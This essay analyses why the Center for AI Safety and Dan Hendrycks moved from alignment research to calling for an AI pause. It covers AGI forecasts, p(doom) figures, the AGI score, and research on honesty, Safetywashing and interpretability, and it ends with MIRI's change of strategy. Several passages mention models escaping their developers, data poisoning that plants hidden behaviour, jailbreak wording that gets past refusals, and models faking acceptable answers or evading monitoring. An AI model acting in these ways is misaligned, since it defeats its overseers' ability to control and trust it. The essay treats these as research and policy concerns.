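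If a company takes risks because of competition, it will follow a rule as long as its rivals must too. But if some of its leaders would knowingly gamble with human survival, they may evade the rule or write it to suit themselves, and a government would do better to put inspectors inside the company or stop the work altogether. Better alignment research wouldn't remove the danger from such leaders either.

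Hendrycks nevertheless kept advising AI companies for another ten weeks, until the day of the panel. Perhaps he thought he could still do some good there, or distrusted Anthropic more than the companies he advised. His criticism of Anthropic was convenient for xAI, its competitor and his former client. The statement says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it names only Anthropic.

He may also have left to protect the campaign. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 pointed out that he had a stake in Gray Swan, a startup that tested AI models for safety and might have gained business from the bill, and he gave up his shares. He would have drawn similar criticism if he had called for a pause while still advising AI companies. He gave up a chance to influence those companies from within, so his departure is better evidence of lost trust than the statement is, but a wish to avoid a conflict of interest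 could also explain it.

### The election and the timing of the call

On the panel, Hendrycks took the midterm results as a sign of voters' concern about AI and expected 2027 to be a very interesting year for regulation. Eight days earlier, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had been more cautious in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #85*, writing that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people named other factors, such as the cost of living.

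Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also doubted that AI had decided many votes, but thought the Democrats' victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Hashim reported the morning after the election that the party might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. In September, however, President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*. If he vetoed a pause, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. With those seat counts, that would require every Democrat and at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

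If a pause had to wait for the next president in January 2029, someone who expected dangerous AI in a median of two years would give the pause only a 47% chance of coming first. Someone with a ten-year median would give it an 86% chance. Hendrycks's interest in 2027 suggests that he hoped for something sooner. Trump could still change his mind, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* had reported that spring that American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing.

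Hendrycks's interest in a slowdown can't have come from the midterms, though. Choussat and Khoja published their inspection plan in August, before the makeup of the next Congress was known, and he had suggested its premise even earlier. He could have been preparing for a political opening he expected, as he had with the strategy paper, but he must already have thought a slowdown was worth having.

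Rapid progress in AI could explain that earlier interest. In early July, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered benchmark scores that suggested rapid gains, and in early August it reported that internal models had escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic. Events like these could have shortened Hendrycks's timelines. They could also have convinced him that companies were careless with the systems they already had, which would be a reason for a pause even if his forecast hadn't changed. They also alarmed voters, which helped create the political opening.

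Of the three explanations, lost trust in companies has the strongest support. Hendrycks gave it as his reason for wanting a blunter measure, and two months before the election he had questioned the motives of people inside the companies. Shorter timelines probably contributed too, because he asked for an immediate pause, before the US and China had agreed on how to verify one. But he didn't cite a date as a reason on the panel, and someone who had always expected AGI around 2030 could have made the same request after watching companies resist milder rules for two years.

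## The forecasts its leaders have given

Hendrycks has put numbers on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but his public statements about when AGI will arrive are vague. The best source at CAIS for a date is Adam Khoja, a researcher who co-wrote its essays on deterrence and inspection. In October 2025, Khoja gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, using a definition that he, Hendrycks and others had just published.

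### Hendrycks's probabilities of doom

People who worry about AI often call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". Some use it to mean human extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and others include lesser disasters. Most of these estimates don't specify a time period, so someone who expects AGI in 2070 and someone who expects it in 2028 can give the same p(doom).

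In 2023 Hendrycks said that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him and gives the year but not the occasion. His 80% figure is the highest single figure on the page. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 70% the same year, and Yoshua Bengio gave about 20%. All three signed CAIS's extinction statement, so its signatories differed widely about the odds.

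Hendrycks had lowered his 80% estimate to about 50% by the Lawfare interview of March 2025, and he credited the drop first to better strategy. A footnote in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* helps to interpret the change by distinguishing people with a high p(doom) who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from those who think it could but won't.

Hendrycks sounds more like the second person. Suppose, for illustration, that he put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if governments never found a workable strategy and 10% if they did. A p(doom) of 80% would then mean he gave governments a 12.5% chance of finding one, and a p(doom) of 50% would mean he gave them an even chance. His p(doom) could have dropped by 30 points without any change in his timelines or his view of alignment.

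The rise between 2021 and 2023 is harder to explain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those years and could have persuaded Hendrycks that AGI was closer, but they also set off a commercial race. He told TIME in 2023 that competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor", and he stood by that after joining xAI, one of the competitors. A race makes catastrophe more likely whether AGI is five years away or 25, although it probably also brings AGI closer.

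### How the AGI score works

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare when each forecaster has a different event in mind. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to fix this by turning their definition into a test. They took ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century by studying how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10% of the AGI score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

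| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
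| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Each ability breaks down further. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 got four of those ten points, two for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability. GPT-5 got all ten. A third of GPT-5's overall gain of 30 points came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

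Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it. A tester might ask the model to repeat an address from a conversation earlier that day, or to keep using a format it learned last week. Both models scored zero because they stopped learning when their training ended. Companies get around this by giving a model everything it needs in one very long text. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that mistaking them for real breadth will lead people to misjudge when AGI is coming.

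The equal weights are the easiest part to criticize. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asked whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however well it scored elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of formula matters because if one multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, a single zero would make the total zero, and GPT-5 would do no better than GPT-4.

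Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of this. They wrote that a model with a score of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Grading also involves some judgment. The definition is a list of tasks that anyone can try on a model by hand, so two careful graders may reach different totals. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a model to perform well when prompted. The score rose by about 12 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a disagreement of three points would move the arrival of AGI by about three months, which is tolerable for a forecast measured in years.

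A bigger problem is that the published scores are old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its scores for a frontier model from the same original table.

AI has advanced a long way since GPT-5. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 17 a year between the last two. These figures can't be converted into AGI scores, because a model could score higher on the index by improving at mathematics and programming while still retaining nothing between sessions.

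### An even chance by the end of 2028

The only statement about timing in *A Definition of AGI* is that the remaining barriers made a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year". Nearly anyone could have agreed with that in October 2025. The co-authors included both Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of optimistic claims about AI, and people who expected AGI soon, so they would have found it hard to agree on a more specific forecast.

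Khoja was more specific the same month. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) considered how large an advance was needed in each ability where GPT-5 had lost points. They distinguished between ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would probably close most of the gaps. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. GPT-5 still gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of factual recall, but Anthropic's models did so much less often, which suggested that the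 problem was fixable. Khoja and Hiscott had less evidence for intuitive physics, where they relied mostly on the fact that progress in AI tends to raise many scores at once. The best models barely beat guessing when researchers asked them whether the events in a video were physically possible.

Long-term memory storage was the exception. They called it the most uncertain of the gaps and thought closing it would take a standard breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift.

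Khoja then gave his own forecast: a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with full marks on everything except long-term storage would score only 90%, so a score above 95% requires more than half of the storage points. The forecast therefore depends largely on when somebody will work out how to make models keep learning. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 happens to reach 95% in the summer of 2028, close to Khoja's median, but both models scored zero on storage, so there is no progress there to extrapolate.

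The article states that its opinions are not necessarily shared by Khoja's coauthors on the definition, but also that Hendrycks gave substantial input throughout the drafting. He would probably not have put that much work into an argument he thought was wrong, and the forecast fits his remark in March 2025 that AGI was possible within the next few years. But he could think the argument reasonable and still expect AGI in, say, 2032. Khoja's numbers are therefore good evidence of what people at CAIS considered plausible, but only fair evidence of Hendrycks's own median.

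When Khoja and Hiscott's essay later went out again to subscribers, Khoja added a note that "the latest batch of models" had made him more confident in the forecast, but he left both probabilities and their dates unchanged. If he had become surer that AGI would arrive by 2028, he would have raised the 50%, so he more likely meant that events were supporting the analysis.

The forecast is also about public release, and a company could have such a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Khoja did not say whether he was allowing for a government slowdown of the kind he later helped to design, which should make his forecast wrong if it worked.

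### Forecasts of other events

Outside forecasters published much shorter timelines in November 2026. On November 10 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress.

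| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoja | October 2025 | A public model with an AGI score above 95% | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Ord | July 2026 | AI able to take over the world or at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
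| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Khoja and Erdil were forecasting different things, so the twelve-year gap between their dates in the last column doesn't mean that Khoja is twelve years more pessimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of powerful AI and note that some could come before AGI and others after it. "Recursive AI" does all of AI research on its own, which is close to Kokotajlo's first event. "Replacement AI" does almost every job better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, which sounds much like Erdil's full automation.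 Khoja was forecasting something less demanding, a machine with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, so he and Erdil could agree about every model released over the next decade and still give dates more than ten years apart.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the intelligence explosion. Erdil told Patel that the main question is whether AIs could keep improving AI research for a long time using a fixed stock of chips and data. If they could, ten years of progress might fit into about six months. He didn't think the evidence was strong enough to expect this. Kokotajlo thought that progress would probably speed up a lot once the research was fully automated. Hendrycks's account of an intelligence recursion is closer to Kokotajlo's view, but Hendrycks gave no date for when one would begin.

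### What Khoja's median implies for research

Khoja's median, the end of 2028, was 2.1 years away on the day Hendrycks called for a pause. With the lead times used earlier, six years for research and two for state work, the decision rule implies that a CAIS researcher who accepted that median should stay in alignment research only if it seemed at least 3.7 times as effective as state work. The threshold is 1.2 for Erdil's 2040, 1.3 for Ord's 2038, and 12 for a median at the end of 2027, which is roughly Kokotajlo's for automated research.

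Khoja's figures don't quite fit the constant yearly rate behind the rule. If AGI hasn't come by the end of 2028, his two probabilities imply a 60% chance that it comes in the following two years, while the constant rate implies 48%. His figures can replace the constant rate for one pair of dates. State work ready by the end of 2028 has a 50% chance of being in time, and research ready by the end of 2030 has a 20% chance, so the research would have to be 2.5 times as effective to be equally worthwhile. The constant rate gives 1.9, so it understates the case for leaving slow research.

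Both calculations treat an AGI score of 95% as the point at which it becomes too late, but the real deadline could easily be earlier or later. If the deadline is instead an AI that can run its own research, and that AI comes two years after Khoja's AGI, the threshold falls from 3.7 to about 2. If it comes a year before, the threshold rises to 12. Hendrycks and his co-authors allow for either order, so this uncertainty matters more than the exact shape of Khoja's forecast.

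The assumed lead times matter even more. Much of what CAIS publishes becomes useful in far less than six years, since a company can run a new honesty test within months. If research takes one year and state work two, the researcher with Khoja's median should stay in research unless state work is at least 1.4 times as effective. Someone who believed Khoja would have good reason to stop training doctoral students but little reason to stop working on quick tests and fixes. That resembles what CAIS did from 2025, when it closed its computing cluster to new applicants and kept producing measurements, though a shortage of money for the cluster would have had the same result.

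A single median also doesn't show the range of dates a forecaster considers plausible. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept his 2038 median, which he treated as the deadline for alignment, but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He wanted governments to prepare for early AI and to build institutions, treaties and technical methods that take many years. An organization that followed this advice would continue some slow projects even if its director thought 2028 was the most likely date. CAIS's beginners' course and its new institute in Washington may be examples of such projects.

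### Whether the forecasts moved first

If shorter timelines caused CAIS's change of activity, one would hope to see the forecasts move first. The dated statements are few enough to set beside the main steps in its work:

| Date | Stated forecast | CAIS's work |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hendrycks's p(doom) is about 20% | Hendrycks's plan to recruit a third of the field |
| 2023 | Hendrycks's p(doom) is above 80%; CAIS cites "unknown timelines" | Extinction statement; Action Fund forms |
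| March 2025 | Hendrycks's p(doom) is about 50%; he thinks AGI is possible within a few years | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| October 2025 | Khoja's median is the end of 2028 | The AGI definition |
| After October 2025 | Khoja keeps his dates and is more confident in them | Frontier Security Institute and inspection plan, both in 2026 |
| November 2026 | Hendrycks cites no date on the DealBook panel | Call for a pause |

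*The 2021 figure is Hendrycks's recollection in 2023.*

The large rise in Hendrycks's p(doom) came between 2021 and 2023, and CAIS began its political work at the end of that period. This is the closest match between a stated belief and a change of activity. But p(doom) is the chance of catastrophe, not when it would come, and at the end of 2023 CAIS was still telling supporters that it didn't know how long they had. If CAIS had started lobbying mainly because of a new and much earlier date, it would probably have mentioned the date.

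His p(doom) then fell to about 50% by March 2025, yet 20 months later he asked for far more than he had when it was above 80%. His estimate may have risen again in the meantime, or his requests may never have followed it closely, since a 50% chance of catastrophe would justify almost any measure he thought governments might adopt.

CAIS had been lobbying for two years when Khoja published his timeline forecast. About six months before that forecast, Hendrycks had said only that AGI was possible soon. Both statements came after the lobbying began, so they aren't evidence that beliefs about timelines came first. Those beliefs could still have been an early cause, because a person can hold a belief for years before publishing it.

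The call for a pause is somewhat different, because a forecast can become more urgent without changing. When Khoja published his median, the end of 2028 was 3.2 years away and the threshold in the decision rule was 2.4. By the time of the DealBook panel, the threshold had risen to 3.7. Someone who thought research was three times as effective as state work would have stayed in research in October 2025 and left it by November 2026 without changing any of their views. The outside forecasters who revised their dates that autumn mostly moved toward the years Khoja had already named, so if Hendrycks shared Khoja's view, their revisions would have given him less new reason to act than they gave other people.

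## What its leaders have said about solving alignment

Someone who accepted Khoja's dates would still need to judge the prospects of alignment research before deciding to leave it. Hendrycks has written about those prospects since 2021, and his views have changed less than CAIS's activities have. From the start, he wrote about reducing the danger from AI models rather than removing it, and he doubted that companies under competitive pressure would put safety first. He has also stayed hopeful about particular methods.

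### A plan to reduce risk

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes alignment as building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. It identifies four technical obstacles. Values such as well-being are hard to measure. A model may know what people value and still not act on it. It may exploit errors in the measure, as one AI did in a boat-racing game, scoring highly while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Pursuing a goal can also have unintended side effects, even when the model doesn't exploit it.

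They suggested research on each obstacle but said only that a strong research community could "drive down these risks". In his comments on the paper, Hendrycks wanted the field to treat AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. Engineers make reactor accidents rare but don't eliminate the risk. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author argued that going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% would be highly valuable. If those figures were the yearly chances of avoiding a disaster, the average wait for one would rise from 1,000 years to 10,000.

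The two of them used a standard formula from safety engineering in a 2022 post on the EA Forum, part of a series called Pragmatic AI Safety:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Alignment reduces the hazard, which is the model's own tendency to pursue the wrong goals. Monitoring reduces exposure by catching problems early, and robustness reduces vulnerability. If research halved all three, the risk would fall to an eighth, even with none of them completely solved. The reduction may be smaller if one failure causes another, since a model that tends to deceive people may also learn to evade their monitoring. In an undated talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks treated alignment as a backstop that would keep a model safe if some control techniques failed.

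The EA Forum post also rated research areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability, with three as the highest mark any area received. These are nine of its ratings:

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models honest | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Making models averse to gaining power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated research in moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
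| Resisting adversaries | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Expressing uncertainty accurately | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Finding hidden "Trojan" behavior | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The post classed the first four areas as alignment. None of the nine areas scored three for tractability, but most scored two, so Hendrycks was neither confident nor despairing. The ratings mostly concern the next few steps. Research on power-seeking, for example, had "an abundance of low-hanging fruit" because almost nobody had tried it. That is a good reason for another researcher to work on the problem, but it doesn't show how far away a solution is.

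### Steering a model from the inside

CAIS's most hopeful technical work began in 2023 with representation engineering, a way to read and change a model's internal activity. In a simplified version, researchers give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they ask for an honest or a dishonest answer. They record the activity of many neurons and find the typical difference between the two cases. They can then look for that difference as the model answers new prompts, or add it to the model's activity to make the model more honest.

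In *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a November 2023 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Hendrycks discussed how this technical approach to alignment could help people understand deception in AI. The Action Fund had formed four months earlier, so he was promoting the approach while starting a lobbying organization.

In 2024, CAIS researchers and their collaborators used the same idea against misuse, in a method called circuit breakers. Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers look for wording that gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers instead disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful answers, so the model should fail to give one even if the wording is new. This is grounds for hope because developers needn't foresee every attack. But a model that resists bad users could still have bad goals of its own.

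The MASK results of 2025 were more sobering, since representation engineering only partly fixed the models' dishonesty.

### Which safety scores measure safety

By 2024, CAIS was questioning how much of the field's apparent progress was real. *Safetywashing* (2024) checked whether dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks rose with their general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. On many benchmarks, they did. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as an advance in safety.

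If the correlation between a safety test and general ability were 0.9, differences in ability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9 squared), and little of it could be due to safety research. A correlation near zero would suggest that the test measures something that doesn't improve just because models become more capable.

A high correlation could be good news for some problems, which might shrink without anyone working on them, but others probably won't. In their 2022 EA Forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author saw little evidence that honesty improves with ability, and noted that lying may work better for a model that is good at it. *Safetywashing* therefore gives reason to doubt the field's record, but it doesn't show that alignment is intractable. It proposes defining safety research by goals that can be separated from general capability, which assumes that progress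 on such goals is possible.

### Models with values of their own

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave more reason to worry about the alignment problem itself. Its researchers asked language models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then tested whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model picks the higher one. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such function can fit. The researchers found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

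A model can pursue a stable goal against its developers' wishes only if its preferences are coherent, and its developers may not have chosen that goal. *Utility Engineering* warned that "purely adjusting external behaviors may not suffice" as AIs become more autonomous, because a model could learn to give acceptable answers while its values stayed the same. It proposed changing the values directly, "before AI scales beyond our ability to guide it", which implies a deadline but doesn't give a date.

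*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on pleasure and pain in language models, points out that the choices in *Utility Engineering* were hypothetical. A model might have coherent preferences about hypothetical outcomes that don't affect how it acts. CAIS's later study of AI well-being partly addressed this by using transcripts of conversations, including ones involving office chores, users in distress and attempts to bypass safeguards. The larger models again had more coherent preferences. But the review notes that this evidence was still mostly behavioral, so it reveals little about how the preferences arise inside the models.

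### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model by its internal parts, looking for the neurons or circuits of neurons that carry out a particular task. If this worked well enough, an inspector could find a model's plan to deceive people without relying on its statements. In April 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

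A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field deserved less money and attention. Their main argument was that compressing a leading model into an explanation a person can hold in mind would lose the rare cases, where dangerous behavior is often found. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They also pointed out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule.

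Their other argument was the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried different data and the pattern vanished.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons explained less of the model's performance.
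- Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into a small number of active features, which researchers hope to understand. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on all this "roughly nonexistent" and advised planners to assume that the approach would fail.

Amodei's essay predates these points, but it describes uses for interpretability that don't require a full explanation of a model. Amodei wrote that interpretability could help where the law requires reasons for a decision, and that it could show scientists what an AI has learned about DNA and proteins. The argument about size is weaker against these uses. An inspector might find one sign of deception in a model without understanding the rest of it, much as a doctor can find a broken bone on an X-ray without understanding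 the whole body.

Finding nothing would be much less useful, though. An inspector who understands 5% of a model and sees no deception there has learned little about the other 95%, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is strongest when a company wants to prove that its model is safe. Their list of failures is weaker evidence about the future, because several of the methods were early and the researchers who exposed their faults often worked in the same field. Both sides also had a stake, since Amodei's company invests heavily in interpretability and Hendrycks helped develop the alternative his essay recommends.

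That alternative was representation engineering, which also studies a model's internal activity but looks for broad patterns across many neurons. According to the essay in AI Frontiers, researchers had used it to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. Hendrycks and Hiscott called it "cause for optimism" that safety could advance without mechanistic understanding. Hendrycks had also held this low opinion of interpretability for years. Transparency, the broader area that includes it, was one of the two areas rated least tractable in 2022. The essay is therefore poor evidence that he had recently lost faith in alignment research as a whole.

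### Hope and doubt in 2026

CAIS released four pieces of research in spring 2026 that point in different directions. In a June summary, CAIS (2026) reported that no leading model it tested was both even-handed in tone and equally helpful on left-wing and right-wing topics. Its researchers then trained a model to be more consistent, which greatly reduced its bias and left it about as helpful as before. This is a success for alignment in the narrow sense that they measured an unwanted behavior and reduced it through training.

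The paper on AI betrayal was more discouraging. An attacker can put documents on the internet that plant a hidden behavior in any model trained on them, and the developer will struggle to detect it. The damage grows as models become more powerful and gain access to more sensitive systems. CAIS saw a possible benefit, since a government that can't trust its own AI may be more careful with it, but this deterrent depends on a technical problem staying unsolved.

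"Eigenism", which Hendrycks wrote alone, considers what an AI might have reason to care about. According to CAIS, it argues that safety can't depend on control alone, because a constrained AI obeys only while people are stronger than it is. Hendrycks suggests that an AI should build a long shared history with individual people, so that its sense of itself comes to include their well-being.

Hendrycks is doubtful here about control but hopeful about alignment. The idea has obvious difficulties. An AI devoted to one person might help that person against everyone else, and an argument about what an AI has reason to care about doesn't establish what a trained model will care about. Still, someone who thought alignment was hopeless would have had little reason to propose it, and Hendrycks published it less than six months before he called for a pause.

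The June summary concluded that "none of these problems are solved" but that researchers could study and act on them, which was "reason for hope". Organizations promoting their own research tend to sound hopeful, so the admission that the problems remain unsolved is probably more reliable than the optimism.

### Four claims about alignment

People who say that alignment research won't save us may mean any of four things:

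| Claim | What more research could achieve | Closest statement | Does CAIS hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is impossible | Nothing | CAIS saw "reason for hope" in its unsolved problems (2026) | No |
| Alignment research is too slow | A solution, perhaps after dangerous AI arrives | Hendrycks and colleagues warned that "postponing machine learning safety research increases the likelihood of accidents" (2021) | Partly |
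| Alignment can work for one model but not for a fast-changing population | Safer individual models | The strategy paper called loss of control in a full-speed recursion "highly likely and the default" (2025) | Yes, for a race at full speed |
| Alignment isn't enough, because states and companies compete | Methods that developers may not use | Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that competition "may pressure companies and regulators to take shortcuts on safety" (2021) | Yes, since 2021 |

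The 2022 EA Forum post includes the claim that alignment is impossible, in the form of an objection that nobody can overcome an AI's drive for power. Hendrycks and his co-author listed this among criticisms they did not necessarily accept, and they gave that research area a two for tractability. CAIS still says in its research principles that it strives to "solve the technical challenge at the heart of AI safety".

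The worry about slowness was at first a reason to do more research. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that about 75% of the most important decisions for a system's safety come early in its development, and they thought safety methods needed years of testing. A published proof of the four color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map, went unchallenged for years before someone found a flaw. A safety method could also have a flaw that goes unnoticed for years, and if AI improves quickly, people may depend on the method before anyone finds it.

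The difference between one model and a population matters because errors can build up over the generations of an intelligence recursion. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on the right goals, and nobody can repair a failure. The goals then have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and about an 8% chance of surviving 50. If alignment research raised the figure for each generation to 99%, the chance of surviving 50 would be about 61%. Progress on single models would therefore help a great deal, but a result that looks excellent in one test could still be far too weak for a recursion.

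Competition limits alignment research in a different way, because a method protects nobody until developers use it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers find a good method in time, a 50% chance that it keeps working through a recursion, and a 40% chance that every leading developer adopts it. If all three must happen, the chance of success is 12%. Better research that raised the first figure to 90% would bring the total to 18%, while a law that raised the chance of adoption to 80% would bring it to 24%. So someone could think alignment is quite tractable and still prefer to work on the law.

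In this example, state work also makes research more valuable. Raising the chance of finding a method from 60% to 90% adds six percentage points to the chance of success when adoption is at 40%, but 12 when it is at 80%. Believing that alignment isn't enough can therefore be a reason to support both kinds of work, as CAIS told its supporters in 2023.

### Whether the doubt came first

Hendrycks's oldest doubts predate CAIS. In 2021, he and colleagues cited the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, as an example of how competition can lead a company to cut corners. They wrote that policy and governance would be "integral to safe deployment". In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author expected that methods for limiting an AI's power would have to withstand "competition and productivity pressures". CAIS built its cluster and courses, and paid for its prizes, after its director had published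 these views, so the views alone can't explain why it later took up lobbying.

The newer doubts came too late to explain the first political work. The Action Fund formed in 2023, a year before *Safetywashing* and about a year and a half before *Utility Engineering*. The doubts could have influenced the later steps, since *Utility Engineering* appeared in February 2025, a month before the strategy paper, and CAIS's researchers would have known the results earlier. Hendrycks's remark in March 2025 about safety research at AI companies is the best evidence of a loss of faith, but his reason was competition, which he had been writing about for four years.

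His view of governments seems to have changed more. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that strong safety rules almost always came after a disaster, and that lobbying or fear of foreign competitors might obstruct them. They expected research to help by giving regulators ready-made solutions to require. By 2025, Hendrycks expected most of the reduction in risk to come from relations between states. In the earlier decision model, that change alone could have led him to switch.

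The political response to the 2023 extinction statement may have encouraged him, since it came before any disaster. After large AI companies opposed SB 1047, as the 2021 paper would have led him to expect, he asked governments for a much stronger measure.

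## How organizations with similar fears chose differently

Many people who work on AI safety share Khoja's timelines or Hendrycks's doubts about alignment, and many of them still do technical research. If those beliefs were enough to move an organization into politics, other organizations that hold them should have made the same move. One other organization did turn to politics, and it published its reasons.

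### MIRI's announced change of mind

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk. It took up theoretical research in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy program in 2017.

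In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. In his strategy update, he stated outright the two beliefs that outsiders try to infer from CAIS's conduct. He thought it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He also reported a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, in which the median forecast put AGI nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that MIRI had grown more hopeful, relatively speaking, that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time.

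Under the decision rule used earlier, if research takes six years to have an effect and state work takes two, a nine-year median forecast makes research the better choice only if it is more than 1.36 times as effective as state work. Anyone at MIRI who thought it was one and a half times as effective should have stayed in research. The forecast alone was only a mild reason to leave, so MIRI must have left mainly because of its low opinion of alignment research and its rising opinion of governments.

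The order of events suggests the second of these mattered a great deal. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in December 2020 that the research program begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky saw no way out "through hard work alone". Yet MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and talking to other researchers, because a worldwide halt seemed even harder to achieve than a technical solution.

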